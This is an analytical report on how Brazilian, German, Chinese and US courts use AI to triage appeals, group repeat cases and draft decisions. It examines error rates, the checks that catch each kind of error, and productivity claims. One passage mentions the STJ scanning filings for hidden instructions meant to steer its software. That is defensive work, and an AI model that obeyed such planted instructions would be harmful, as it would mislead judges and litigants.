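According to the STJ, the committee was still discussing in May 2026 how to automate grouping by theme and stop identical claims from going to different judges, and it arranged a separate meeting on this. Any solution would have to fit with the draw for assigning cases, which exists partly to prevent anyone from choosing the judge. If the court sent a whole group to one judge's chambers, that judge and the staff who chose which appeals belonged in the group would have great influence over how those appeals were decided.

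### VitórIA and new themes at the STF

In May 2023, the STF launched VitórIA, a counterpart to VICTOR for new questions. It groups incoming appeals by meaning so that staff can spot issues that may need a new theme. In *O resgate do valor constitucional do recurso extraordinário pela repercussão geral*, Dourado and Castro, two officials who work on precedents at the court, found at least nine themes in which the judges' opinions mention VitórIA. For one of these themes, the tool helped staff identify at least 247 appeals with similar legal questions.

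Grouping can lead the court to refuse appeals as well as hear them. The STF may create a theme to declare that an issue has no general repercussion, for example because it concerns ordinary federal law rather than the constitution. A grouping error could then affect people whose appeals raised a constitutional point that the others did not.

In Theme 1302, for example, grouping helped show how many appeals raised the same issue. Two earlier STF rulings on the fees that lawyers pay to the bar association appeared to rest on conflicting reasons, and judges disagreed about which courts should hear claims for unpaid fees. An appellant pointed out the conflict. With VitórIA's help, staff found 169 appeals on the subject, and the court's president cited that number when he proposed the theme.

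### Facts in Stuttgart, ranked cases in China

The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart built a tool for one kind of dispute, lawsuits by car buyers against manufacturers including Volkswagen and Mercedes over software that allegedly reduced emissions only during official tests. The state's justice ministry told the state parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, that the court's specialised panels had each received more than 3,000 diesel appeals.

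The tool, OLGA, searches the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the reply in each file, and extracts details such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer recalled the car. The panels' judges chose the details and defined the categories, according to *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal* (Spoenle, 2026). The judges can filter for several details at once and schedule similar cases with the same lawyers on the same day. OLGA shows where in the file it found each detail. If the entries conflict, the judge decides how to treat the case.

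The higher regional court in Karlsruhe also uses OLGA. In its later answer, published in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Justiz Baden-Württemberg* (2025), the ministry describes the groups as virtual stacks that judges can work through together. It argues that specialised tools need less training data than general ones and make errors that are easier to trace. The ministry was not pursuing systems that propose decisions.

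A 2023 change in German law shows the value of extracting facts from appeals. After a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed car buyers to claim between 5% and 15% of the purchase price even without proof of intent. But a buyer gets nothing if the car's remaining value plus the benefit from driving it exceeds the price. Suppose two appeals from the same template each concern a car that cost €30,000. One owner has had €14,000 of use from a car still worth €17,000, so no loss remains. The other has had €12,000 of use from a car now worth €13,000, so there may still be a claim. Whole-text embeddings of the two appeals would probably be almost identical.

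OLGA also needed new categories and information after the ruling. The date of a car's first registration, for example, now helped establish its remaining value, but it was often missing from the file or hard to extract. The panels therefore agreed on a standard order to request the missing facts from the parties.

Fewer than 5,000 of the more than 28,000 diesel appeals remained by autumn 2025, according to Spoenle. OLGA probably helped, but the 2023 ruling had also given the judges a basis for resolving the pending appeals, and diesel litigation had subsided by 2025.

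China's courts use similar-case search across many kinds of dispute. The Supreme People's Court issued guidance in 2020 that requires judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, such as when no clear rule exists. The search gives judges earlier decisions to consider, whereas grouping similar appeals in Brazil can lead courts to suspend thousands of cases.

Researchers developing this kind of search have tested models on thousands of decisions published by the Supreme People's Court. Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* that a model receives three cases and must decide whether the first is closer to the second or the third. The test measures only ranking, so a model could do well on it and still give a court no reliable way to decide where a group of similar appeals should end.

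### Do binding answers reduce repeat cases?

Grouping saves the most work if deciding a question once keeps similar cases from coming back. Tinarrage and colleagues examined whether this happened with five binding precedents, which are short rules that lower courts and public bodies must follow. A 2004 reform gave the STF the power to issue them. The five concern the use of handcuffs, defence lawyers' access to evidence, interest on government debts, prisoners' moves to less strict regimes and public servants' pay.

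Citations alone could not show how many cases on each subject reached the court before the precedent existed. The researchers therefore took 29,743 STF decisions that cited at least one of the ten most-cited precedents, removed the citations and dates, and trained models to recognise which decisions belonged to each of the five. They then applied the models to 634,068 administrative and criminal law decisions from a collection covering 1989 to 2018, to find cases on the same subjects that did not cite the precedents.

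On labelled test decisions, an SVM using TF-IDF word weights achieved F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.99. Longformer, a neural language model designed for long texts, scored 0.95 to 0.99, and a basic keyword search scored 0.77 to 0.93. But the neural models detected some important legal events that the SVM with TF-IDF missed. These scores come from the smaller collection, where every decision cited one of ten precedents. Finding the right cases among hundreds of thousands of unlabelled decisions is harder, and the researchers had to check those results by reading documents and studying how the predictions changed over time.

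Citations of all five precedents in the STF's decisions trended upward, although they were expected to rise at first and then fall as courts got used to each rule. The researchers concluded that the causes differed from one precedent to another.

The handcuffs precedent suggests one possible cause. Binding precedents were meant to keep cases away from the STF, but they also allow an affected party to file a complaint directly with the court when a lower court disobeys one. "Complaint" and "procedural ruling" were among the terms that most often led Longformer to classify a case as a handcuffs case.

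The precedents may have helped even though the numbers rose, because the STF's caseload was already growing and might have grown faster without them. The data also end before VitórIA launched, so the study tests the effect of settling a question, not the effect of grouping software. Still, the increase gives courts reason to doubt that a binding answer will reduce their intake on its own.

### New arguments under old answers

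The main objection to grouping is that an appeal with a new argument or an important difference in its facts may be matched to a precedent that doesn't fit it. Lawyers often reuse standard petitions. Suppose a lawyer copies 39 paragraphs and adds a new one that ought to change the outcome. If the software averages the paragraphs' embeddings, and the new paragraph has nothing in common with the others, the appeal's similarity to a petition with only standard paragraphs is still 0.9997. The lawyer would have to replace 14 of the 40 paragraphs to bring the similarity below 0.90. Other models weigh text differently, but any method that reduces a long appeal to one embedding can lose a short, decisive passage.

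If the system groups an appeal that raises a new point with older appeals, and staff apply the old answer, the judges may never see the new point. Courts often revise a rule after lawyers bring them better arguments or cases that the rule handles badly. A system that keeps filing those cases under the rule makes the rule look more settled than it is. Ramalho's dissertation on Athos and precedent discusses criticisms of AI in judicial decisions, including opacity and "technological syllogism", a term that suggests the mechanical application of a rule to facts.

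Grouping an appeal with the wrong lead case can also delay it. Jornal de Brasília's *Ministros do STF sugerem priorizar julgamento de casos com repercussão geral* (2026) reports that STF judges have pointed out that a lead case may take years to decide, which prolongs the suspension of other cases and creates uncertainty.

Supporters of grouping reply that people with the same legal problem should get the same answer. Dourado and Castro argue that repeatedly deciding the same question in cases that differ only in the parties' names makes conflicting decisions and unequal treatment more likely. Grouping can also help judges notice an important question. An STJ judge who spends five or six minutes on each appeal could easily overlook a new argument in an ordinary file, but a lead case gets much more attention.

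A court can use a lead case to address a question that the parties did not originally raise. In 2021 Brazil amended its law on misconduct in public office, and the STF soon needed to decide whether the changes applied to existing cases. It chose an appeal from 2012 as the lead case, although that appeal could not have discussed the amendment. This choice helped the law develop quickly.

The reply is persuasive when a court has not yet answered a question, because a large group of appeals can reveal disagreement that individual judges would miss. It is less persuasive after a ruling, when staff are looking for appeals that fit it and a heavy caseload gives them little reason to search for exceptions. Comparing appeals paragraph by paragraph, and highlighting passages that match nothing else in the group, would make exceptions easier to find. Athos can also identify cases in which judges distinguished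 a binding precedent or did not follow it, according to BMA. If many such cases involve the same precedent, the court has good reason to re-examine it.

### How a party can show that its case differs

Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure lets a party ask for a suspended case to continue by showing that it raises a different question from the lead appeals. The request goes to the trial judge or, if the case is on appeal, to the rapporteur in the court that has it. The other side has five days to respond, and the party can appeal against a refusal.

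A party who asks to have a case removed from a group of similar appeals must show a difference that affects the reason for the rule. Suppose Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) is deciding whether banks may charge a fee that their contracts disclose. A customer gains nothing by showing that her loan was larger than the one in the lead case, but if her contract never mentioned the fee, she has a strong argument that her case does not belong in the group. Her lawyer should put that fact near the start of the request and cite the relevant page, because the person reading it may have hundreds of similar files.

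This argument is harder to get before the STJ after the court has ruled. If the local court refuses a special appeal because its own decision follows a repetitive ruling, the customer cannot use the agravo that takes other refusals to the STJ and must file an internal appeal in the local court. The code does require a court that relies on a precedent to identify the precedent's decisive reasons and explain why they fit the case, so a similarity score or a theme number is not enough.

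Even a lead case can be an exception to the general rule established in it. Dourado and Castro quote Justice Luiz Fux, who explained that the STF first sets the rule and then applies it to the case, where a peculiarity sometimes leads to an outcome that departs from the rule.

A party has less protection before formal suspension, when Precedentes may already be holding the appeal as a possible lead case. The code's procedure does not cover this internal step, so the party depends on staff to check daily and release appeals that do not belong there. According to the STJ, the precedents unit also monitors how long the section has held a single candidate while waiting for a second suitable appeal, and tells staff when they must release it.

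## Summarising case files and drafting decisions with language models

An appeal that passes triage and does not have to wait for a lead case reaches a judge's chambers, where someone has to read the file and write a decision. In February 2025 the STJ launched STJ Logos, a system that uses a large language model to help with both jobs. According to the STJ, staff had drafted 261,117 decisions with its main features by the end of June 2026. The drafts amount to a little under a quarter of the decisions the court issued in that time. The STJ also credits the system with a productivity gain of about 25% in the chambers that use it most.

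### From case file to signature

Suppose the bank customer's special appeal has reached a judge's chambers. The file runs to several hundred pages and includes the loan contract, the two earlier rulings, the appeal, the bank's reply and many certificates. According to *O futuro da justiça na era da inteligência artificial* (Leite, 2025), Logos first sorts the file into its main documents.

The staff member handling the case can then type a question into a chat window, such as "Where does the contract mention the disputed fee?" She can also run a command, a saved instruction (often called a prompt) that works on one file after another. A simple example is "Write the report of this appeal."

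The model can only answer from the text it receives. Many systems select that text by retrieval, which splits the file into short passages and uses embeddings to find the ones closest to the question. If a 600-page file makes 1,500 passages and the software sends 20, the model answers without the other 1,480. Newer models can process a whole file of that length but may still miss a sentence in the middle. The STJ's description of Logos does not specify which method the system uses.

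Staff can also search the court's past decisions by asking in ordinary language. In December 2025 the court's technology committee saw another tool, a knowledge base in which each chambers can keep and update its own material. Paulo Sérgio Domingues, a judge on the committee, expected it to make drafts more consistent, according to the STJ.

A Brazilian judgment normally opens with a report on the parties, their claims and the history of the case, followed by the reasons and the result. According to Leite, Logos can write the report, summarise individual filings and highlight passages in the documents that bear on admissibility. In the customer's file, it might highlight the filing date and the paragraph where the state court found that the contract disclosed the fee. Highlights take the reader to the page, so they are easier to check than a report, which people use instead of the pages.

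Logos can then help draft the decision. The staff member corrects the draft and can have the software revise its grammar and style according to settings she selects. The draft then goes to the judge for signature.

### The wording of a command

Each chambers can write its own commands in a library called the *Central de Comandos* and share them with others. The wording of a command can affect who wins a case.

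For example, the STJ does not re-examine evidence in a special appeal, and many appeals fail for that reason. The customer's appeal is borderline because she argues that the state court misread the legal duty to disclose fees, which is a question of law, but her argument depends on what her contract said. One chambers might use the command "Explain why this appeal would require the court to re-examine evidence." Another might write "State whether this appeal can be decided on the facts the lower court found, and give the best argument for each answer." Unlike the second command, the first presupposes that the appeal should fail, and a capable model will supply the explanation.

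Less obvious choices in the instructions, such as wording and length limits, also affect the output. Asking for every ground of appeal with its page number, instead of the "main" arguments, avoids leaving the model to select what to omit. A three-paragraph limit on the reasons works well for an appeal that missed its deadline but badly for one with six grounds.

The wording of a command to Logos stays inside the court, and the parties' lawyers see only the text it produced. In this it differs from a template, whose wording appears in the published decision, where lawyers can recognise and criticise it. The two can otherwise seem similar, since chambers used model decisions and internal instructions long before Logos.

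The STJ encourages its judges and staff to share prompts. In May 2026 it launched a series called *DiáLogos*, in which they present prompts that have worked well so that other teams can copy and adapt them. In August the technology committee suggested making this exchange a formal part of the court's work, according to the STJ. Sharing lets a small team use a prompt that a more experienced one has already corrected, but it also spreads mistakes. If a prompt omits a relevant argument in 2% of appeals and chambers run it on 10,000, about 200 appellants are affected, and they have no way of knowing that others have the same problem.

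A shared command can also spread an interpretation of the law. If one chambers writes its view of the disclosure duty into a command that ten others adopt, that view starts to influence decisions across the court before any panel has ruled on the question. The court could reduce this risk by testing a command on old appeals, including some that succeeded, before other chambers adopt it, and by recording which version of the command produced each draft.

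### The model behind Logos and the claim of independence

Leite reported in March 2025 that Logos used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The model is now old, and the court may well have replaced it since.

The STJ says Logos does not depend technologically on outside companies, because the court's own staff developed the system and it runs in an environment the court controls and monitors. But if Leite is right about GPT-4o, Logos used an outside company's model at launch. The STJ's claim more plausibly means that the court owns the application around the model, including the commands, the access rules and the connection to case files, and can change the model without rebuilding the rest.

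The court's purchases fit that reading. It has signed a contract for access to the main cloud providers, which makes it less dependent on any single supplier but not on suppliers in general. It has also bought servers with graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. According to the STJ, the head of the AI office told the committee in December 2025 that new equipment of this kind was meant to reduce external dependence, so some dependence evidently remained ten months after the launch.

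By August 2026 the STJ was using the new machines to search its collection and to check filings for hidden instructions meant to steer the software. It mentions other functions but doesn't say whether they include drafting. A court can run a model on its own machines if the developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The files then never leave the building and the developer can't withdraw the model, though the court still relies on someone else to train the next one.

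Other Brazilian courts also depend heavily on private products such as GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot, according to Macedo's 2025 dissertation on whether the judiciary should adopt its own language model. Staff may also turn to outside tools on their own. The STJ reported that its committee called for rules on external AI tools in May 2026 and that an internal group was drafting them.

Changing the model changes what the commands do, whoever the supplier is. A command that reliably lists every ground of appeal with one model may skip some with the next, so a court has to test its commands again each time it switches models.

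### Training the staff, then the judges

The STJ began training staff the day after it launched Logos. It made some courses compulsory and organised them by section and chambers. The training focused on writing, refining and using commands to draft documents. By mid-2026, more than 1,100 people had taken part, completing an average of about two courses each. A workshop with UNESCO in May 2025 covered AI and the rule of law, including ways to assess a system's ethical impact, but only 65 staff attended.

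The largest round of training came in 2026. Between April and July, the court trained 891 staff and contractors in 33 in-person classes, according to Correio da Manhã's *Correio Jurídico* (2026). They came from the judges' chambers and the office that handles repetitive appeals. The committee has since approved online classes too, although it had noted in December 2025 that people tend to engage more in person.

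Training for judges came later. In November 2026, Bonin (2026) reported in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* that the court would train its own judges to use Logos. Benjamin's report had already mentioned intense training for judges and staff, but its figures cover only staff. By then, Logos had been in use for 21 months, and judges had been receiving drafts made with it for most of that time.

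The order makes sense for producing drafts, because staff write most of them, but less sense as a safeguard. A judge who has never run a command may not realise that the model's report of a case can change with the wording of the request, or that a draft's polish is little indication of whether it gets the law right.

### MARIA at the STF, and a system in Shenzhen

The STF launched its own writing tool, MARIA (*Módulo de Apoio para Redação com Inteligência Artificial*, or support module for writing with AI), in December 2024. The court gave it three tasks at first. It drafts headnotes, the short summaries at the top of a ruling, from a judge's written opinion. It summarises the case for the report in extraordinary appeals and the related agravos. It also makes a first analysis of complaints that a lower court has disobeyed the STF. Staff can revise the text in the court's electronic system,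 according to Correio da Manhã (2024).

The headnote is the safest of these tasks, because the judge who wrote the opinion can quickly tell whether the summary is accurate. The people checking a report may not have read the case file it summarises. When the CNJ voted on its AI rules in February 2025, MARIA was still used mainly to summarise opinions and reports, according to Itabira Online. It is unclear how much the STF's chambers use it now, or whether they use it to draft whole decisions.

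A mistake in a headnote can still spread widely, because lawyers and judges often search headnotes and may read nothing else. For its criminal section, the STJ also uses AI commands to produce the structured summaries that accompany selected rulings in its case-law database. It now keeps one fully automated search collection and another prepared by analysts. If a language model searches the automated collection, it may rely on summaries that another model wrote. The court could use the analysts' collection to measure how often the automatic summaries are wrong, provided that it runs both methods on the same rulings.

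In China, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced a language-model system in 2024 that assists judges from the filing of a case to the draft judgment. The court hears appeals from the city's district courts and some cases at first instance. Chinese appeal courts can review the facts as well as the law, so a summary there has to represent contracts, witness statements and other evidence fairly. At the STJ, the lower court has usually settled the facts, so the software has less to summarise, but it is more important that the draft states the lower court's findings accurately.

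### How a draft goes wrong

The best-known error language models make is inventing precedents. A model produces likely text, and a ruling's number, date and rapporteur follow such regular patterns that it can easily produce a convincing citation to a ruling that does not exist. Castro (2026) reported in *Inteligência Artificial está transformando o trabalho dos juízes brasileiros* that a first-instance judge in Maranhão was suspended after inspectors found non-existent precedents in AI-assisted rulings.

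A misquoted precedent is harder to spot. Suppose the draft in the customer's case cites a real STJ ruling as holding that banks may charge any fee listed in the contract. The ruling does concern bank fees, but it allowed a fee only because the bank had explained it separately. Someone who looks up the ruling's number will find a genuine ruling on the right subject and may check no further.

An omitted argument is hard to spot because the draft contains nothing to check. If the appellant raised three grounds and the draft answers two of them well, the text seems complete. Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure treats a decision as lacking reasons if it ignores an argument that could have changed the result, and the appellant can ask the court to correct the omission. But this requires another filing, probably to the same chambers, and staff may prepare the answer from the same summary that left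 the argument out.

A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement. The customer's appeal could be described as "The appellant disputes the terms of her loan" or "The appellant argues that the state court applied the wrong disclosure standard". The first suggests a dispute about evidence, which the STJ will refuse to hear, while the second presents a question of federal law. Checking the summary against the file would not reveal an error in either case.

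The remaining danger is that the model writes good reasons for a result someone has already chosen. If a staff member asks for a draft refusing the appeal, the model will write one, and it could probably write an equally fluent draft granting it. People also start from a conclusion and look for reasons afterwards, but they often get stuck when the result is bad, and the difficulty warns them that it may be wrong. A language model rarely gets stuck, so the staff member usually gets no such warning.

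### Error rates on legal questions

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of language models in a Latin American legal system. The team wrote and reviewed 1,042 questions in ten areas of Colombian law and put them to 15 models. The questions included 305 multiple-choice questions with four options, 682 short-answer questions and 55 legal problems that needed a full analysis. The models had to answer from their training, without internet access or a legal database.

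| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Correctness of written answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 0.447 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.9% | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | 0.451 |
| GLM 5.2 | 85.6% | 0.389 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.8% | 0.359 |
| Command R | 57.7% | 0.329 |

The developers of the leading models have since released stronger ones, so the scores are probably below what a court could get today. GLM 5.2 is especially relevant to a court that wants to run a model on its own machines, because its weights are public and it scored close to the best proprietary models on multiple choice.

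The correctness score of 0.451 is a weighted average. Three-quarters of the weight goes to an F1 measure of how well the statements in an answer match those in an expert's reference answer, and the rest goes to similarity of meaning. The score is therefore not the share of answers that were right, and an answer can lose points for a true statement that the expert left out. The written answers were better than the automatic marks suggest, but most still fell short. A legal expert and two students, who checked a sample without knowing which model had written each answer, judged 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while an automatic marker had put the figure at 8.8%.

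The citation results matter more for drafting. In a subset of 350 questions, the models cited 5,140 numbered legal provisions. Only 53.2% of the citations were correct, while 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim and 1.6% to one that did not exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nvidia's Nemotron 49B. GPT-5.4 was also the automatic marker, an apparent conflict of interest, but the human check showed that it marked its own answers more harshly than most.

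Even 90.3% is low for a document with many citations. If each citation independently had a 90.3% chance of being correct, a draft with ten citations would be free of citation errors only 36% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also measured how directly each answer addressed the question. The models scored well, averaging between 0.73 and 0.82, but across 11,055 written answers directness had almost no relationship with correctness (a correlation of 0.08). Wrong answers were about as direct as correct ones, so readers have little reason to trust a draft because it is clear and to the point.

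The models did worst on exact facts. They averaged 0.24 on questions about which judge wrote a ruling and 0.28 on whether a provision exists, compared with 0.51 on distinguishing between legal concepts. A database can supply such exact facts, so a system with good retrieval should do considerably better, though it won't eliminate errors. Earlier US research cited by Manrique and colleagues found that commercial legal tools with retrieval answered incorrectly between 17% and 33% of the time, but those tools used older models.

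Procedural law, which includes the rules on admissibility, tied with administrative law for the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 71% on average. Colombian procedure differs from Brazilian procedure, so the figure does not apply directly to the STJ. The result still suggests that courts should not assume refusals to admit appeals are easy for a language model just because they are short and repetitive.

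An earlier test by some of the same researchers covered Spanish-speaking countries more broadly, using 458 bar-exam-style questions from Bolivia, Colombia and Puerto Rico. The best of five models answered 79.7% correctly. The same researchers found 41 benchmarks for legal language, of which only six were Latin American, and all six were Brazilian and in Portuguese. De Carvalho Neto's test on appeals from Santa Catarina is also in Portuguese, but it measured sorting by area of law. Pires and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing drafting by using the written part of Brazil's bar exam, in which candidates draft petitions and answer legal questions. However, exam questions supply the relevant facts in a few paragraphs, so they don't test whether a model can find those facts in a case file, as a chambers must.

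The most useful test for the STJ would use its own closed cases. Lawyers could list the grounds in a few hundred appeals and have Logos draft the decisions. They could then count how many grounds each draft answered and how many of its citations supported the point they were cited for. The court already has the files and the people to do this.

### Which checks catch which errors

Most errors in a draft need a check of their own.

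| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Link from each citation to the full ruling | Invented rulings, and misquotations if someone reads the passage | Omitted arguments, slanted summaries |
| Search limited to the court's own database | Most invented rulings | Real rulings that do not fit the case, relevant rulings from other courts |
| Comparison of the draft with each ground of appeal | Omitted arguments | Wrong answers to the grounds it covers |
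| Comparison of the report with the appellant's own statement of the question | Slanted summaries | False citations |
| Second draft reaching the opposite result | Reasons that would support either result | Errors that both drafts share |

Linked citations are the easiest to provide, and software can automatically confirm that a ruling exists. But in the Colombian test, checking only for existence would have caught only about 3% of the bad citations. To catch the others, someone has to open the link and read the passage. Checking eight citations at a minute each would take longer than the five or six minutes an STJ judge has for an average appeal. Staff members have time to do this because they each handle far fewer decisions.

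Limiting the search to the court's own decisions keeps other material out of the results, but the model can still add a citation from its training data unless the software blocks citations to rulings the search did not return. The model can also misdescribe a retrieved ruling. A database that includes old decisions needs to mark those the court has since abandoned, or a draft may rely on a real precedent that is no longer good law.

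Asking a second model to review the draft is less reliable than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. On the multiple-choice questions in the Colombian test, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A second model is more useful for narrow checks against a source, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in the linked ruling.

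To catch omitted arguments, staff have to compare the draft with the appeal itself. If they compare it with the summary that Logos wrote, they will miss any ground the summary left out, because the draft will lack it too. The list of grounds should come from the appellant's own headings or from the structured summary that the STJ now lets lawyers attach to their filings. The draft can then show each ground next to the paragraph that answers it, so the judge can see any unanswered ground before signing.

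## What the tools have changed in speed, backlog and accuracy

The first argument for using AI in an overloaded court is that it could reduce delay. Each month of waiting harms a prisoner whose sentence is too long or a pensioner whose benefit the INSS wrongly cut, and a correct ruling three years later cannot fully undo that harm. Supporters also argue, as they do for grouping, that software helps courts treat like cases alike. And if staff spend less time on routine refusals, judges can spend more time on appeals that raise new or difficult questions.

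In June 2026, Edson Fachin, who presides over the STF and the CNJ, defended the use of AI, citing the country's backlog. He expected the technology to help courts identify abuses of procedure without replacing judges, according to Brasil 247.

These are good reasons to want faster courts, but they don't show that a particular tool makes a court faster. The STJ has published enough figures to partly test this, but it introduced Logos during several other large changes, so the tool's effect is hard to isolate.

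### The 25% gain

The STJ bases its productivity figure on the chambers that used Logos for at least a quarter of their drafts. It says they issued about 25% more decisions in January to June 2026 than in the same months of 2024, before the system existed. Comparing the same months removes seasonal patterns, but the figure also includes the effects of anything else that changed in those two years.

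The most useful missing number is the change in output at the other chambers. If chambers that rarely used Logos also issued 20% more decisions, the heavy users' increase was only five percentage points larger. If the other chambers' output fell by 5%, Logos looks more effective than the court claims. The STJ needed each chamber's rate of use to identify the heavy users, so it could produce this comparison with little extra work.

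The court's overall output is a rough substitute. The table uses rounded figures from the STJ's management report for 2024 and its equivalent for 2025.

| Year | Cases received | Cases decided | Change in cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 405,000 | 591,000 | |
| 2023 | 461,000 | 608,000 | +3% |
| 2024 | 485,000 | 698,000 | +15% |
| 2025 | 508,000 | 781,000 | +12% |

The largest rise came in 2024, the year before Logos, when the court issued an average of 349,000 decisions per half-year. In the first half of 2026 it issued 414,248, about 19% more, according to Oliveira, Souza and Pimenta (2026) in *Panorama Tribunais Superiores*. On this basis, the heavy users outpaced the court as a whole by only about six percentage points. The real gap could be even smaller, because several of the court's other measures began in August 2024 or later, so the first half of that year was probably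 slower than the second. It could also be larger, because the court-wide total includes the heavy users themselves and the presidency.

Chambers also chose how much to use Logos. A well-organised team may adopt a new tool early but would have sped up anyway. A chambers with thousands of nearly identical bank appeals can use saved commands more often than one with varied cases, and it can clear its cases faster even without software. The criminal-law chambers had temporary judges drafting for them throughout the 2026 period and none in early 2024. If many heavy users are criminal-law chambers, the study partly measured the work of those judges.

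To produce the gain alone, Logos would have to save more time per draft in chambers that use it less. Suppose drafting time limits a chambers' output and the staff work the same hours as before. If they use Logos for a quarter of their drafts and produce 25% more decisions, the unaided drafts take up 94% of the old working time. That leaves 6% for the assisted drafts, so each must take a fifth as long as an ordinary one. If the staff use Logos for half of their drafts, each assisted draft must take 40% less time, and if they use it for all of them, 20% less. A 25% gain from Logos alone is therefore believable in a chambers that uses it for most of its work, but much less so in one that uses it just enough to qualify for the study.

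The other headline figure, the 261,117 decisions drafted with the help of Logos by June 2026, measures use rather than benefit. It doesn't show how much of each draft was kept or how long the corrections took. The court was also optimistic about an earlier AI tool, Sócrates. Nunes (2022) recalls that the STJ promised a revolution in productivity when it gave Sócrates to its chambers in 2019.

Neither figure measures whether the decisions were right. One inexpensive indicator would be the success rate of requests to correct an omission. If Logos drafts leave out more arguments than ordinary drafts do, that rate should rise in the chambers that use Logos most. The indicator would miss omissions that the parties or the judge overlooked, so the court would also need lawyers to review a sample of decisions without knowing which ones Logos had helped to draft.

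### Why the backlog fell

In October 2024, 190,869 cases were waiting for a first decision in the STJ's three specialised sections. By mid-2026 the number had fallen 61%, to 74,718. Over the same period the court brought in temporary judges, who wrote more than 210,000 drafts.

These are state and federal judges from around Brazil who continue to work in their own courts while drafting remotely for the STJ, whose own judges sign the drafts. Each attends about 50 hours of classes and spends two days in the relevant chambers. The STJ sets output targets and removes judges from the programme if work in their home courts slows down. The programme had 350 judges at its peak and now has about 200.

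The programme reached the sections at different times, which makes it possible to separate part of its effect.

| Section | Temporary judges arrived | Cases waiting then | Cases waiting in mid-2026 | Drafts by temporary judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (criminal law) | October 2024 | 49,885 | 20,589 | 121,300 |
| Second (private law) | August 2025 | 66,707 | 39,484 | 77,873 |
| First (public law) | December 2025 | 24,131 | 17,301 | 21,874 |
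| Sum | | 140,723 | 77,374 | 221,047 |

The sums differ slightly from the STJ's own totals of 74,718 cases and 210,705 drafts, perhaps because the court collected the figures on different days. The differences are too small to affect the overall findings.

In October 2024 the First and Second Sections together had 140,984 waiting cases (the overall total minus the Third Section's 49,885). They had 90,838 when their temporary judges arrived. This drop of about 50,000, more than two-fifths of the whole reduction, happened without help from the programme.

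The two sections' combined backlog fell faster before the temporary judges came (at least 3,700 cases a month) than afterwards (about 3,300). The judges still wrote almost 100,000 drafts for these sections. The backlog there fell by 34,000 after they arrived, so much of their work must have gone into keeping up with new cases, which were arriving faster by 2026. A chambers also tends to clear its easiest cases first, so each further reduction takes more work.

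Logos could explain some of the early fall of 50,000, though not in the first four months, because it launched in February 2025. There are at least four other candidates:

- **New staff.** The STJ hired 214 people between August 2024 and July 2026 and used most of them to fill 118 vacancies in chambers. With 38 posts in each of 33 chambers, filling those vacancies would increase the working staff by about 10%.
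- **The admissibility unit.** It was stopping appeals before October 2024 too, so only an increase in its refusals can explain a change in the backlog. The presidency was already issuing an average of 830 decisions and procedural orders a day in 2024, and its workload was growing, according to the STJ (2024).
- **Online sessions.** In August 2024 the court opened them to almost every type of case. Panels decided 349,628 cases online in the following two years, up 55% from 225,805 in the two years before. This probably did more for the total number of decisions than for this backlog, because single judges make most first decisions.
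- **Repetitive appeals.** The STJ opened 70 new questions in 2024, the most in over a decade. Cases suspended in the lower courts while they wait for an answer do not add to the queue in Brasília.

In its report on the first year of Benjamin's presidency, the STJ listed the temporary judges, the new staff, the admissibility unit and generative AI without saying how much each contributed. The court also trains its temporary judges to use its computer systems, so if they use Logos, the same draft may be counted for both the judges and the AI.

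The smaller backlog benefits litigants, whatever caused it. When a court makes first decisions at a steady rate, the average wait is roughly the number of waiting cases divided by that rate. If the sections made 25,000 first decisions a month, for example, a new case in October 2024 would have waited over seven and a half months, and a new case in mid-2026 about three months.

But a first decision often does not end a case. In the first half of 2026 the STJ received 260,220 cases and closed 265,516, only 2% more, according to Oliveira and colleagues. It issued about 1.6 decisions for every case it closed, because losing parties file internal appeals and requests for correction. Faster drafting makes those filings arrive sooner too. At the court-wide rate of about 34 internal appeals per 100 decisions, an extra 100,000 decisions would lead to about 34,000 more internal appeals.

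### A controlled test in Los Angeles

A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems, because the researchers decide who gets the tool. One such experiment concerns default judgments, which a court can issue when the defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year in debt cases. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, slightly less time than an STJ judge has for an average appeal.

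Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues first audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment. In 10% the court should have awarded less, and in 32% the creditor should have had to amend its papers first. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had major defects.

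The researchers then worked with the court's judges and lawyers to build a tool called the Default Assistant. For each requirement, the software retrieves four or ten pages of the file, and a language model picks out the relevant quotations and tables. The software looks for each of these in the original document and discards any it cannot find. After this check, the model recommends an answer, with links to the pages. The check stops invented quotations from reaching the user, although the model can still misread a real one.

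In the experiment, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students could see the tool's recommendations. Averaged across the requirements, students with the tool were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time. The table leaves out two requirements that every case met. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

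| Requirement | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool | Reduction in errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
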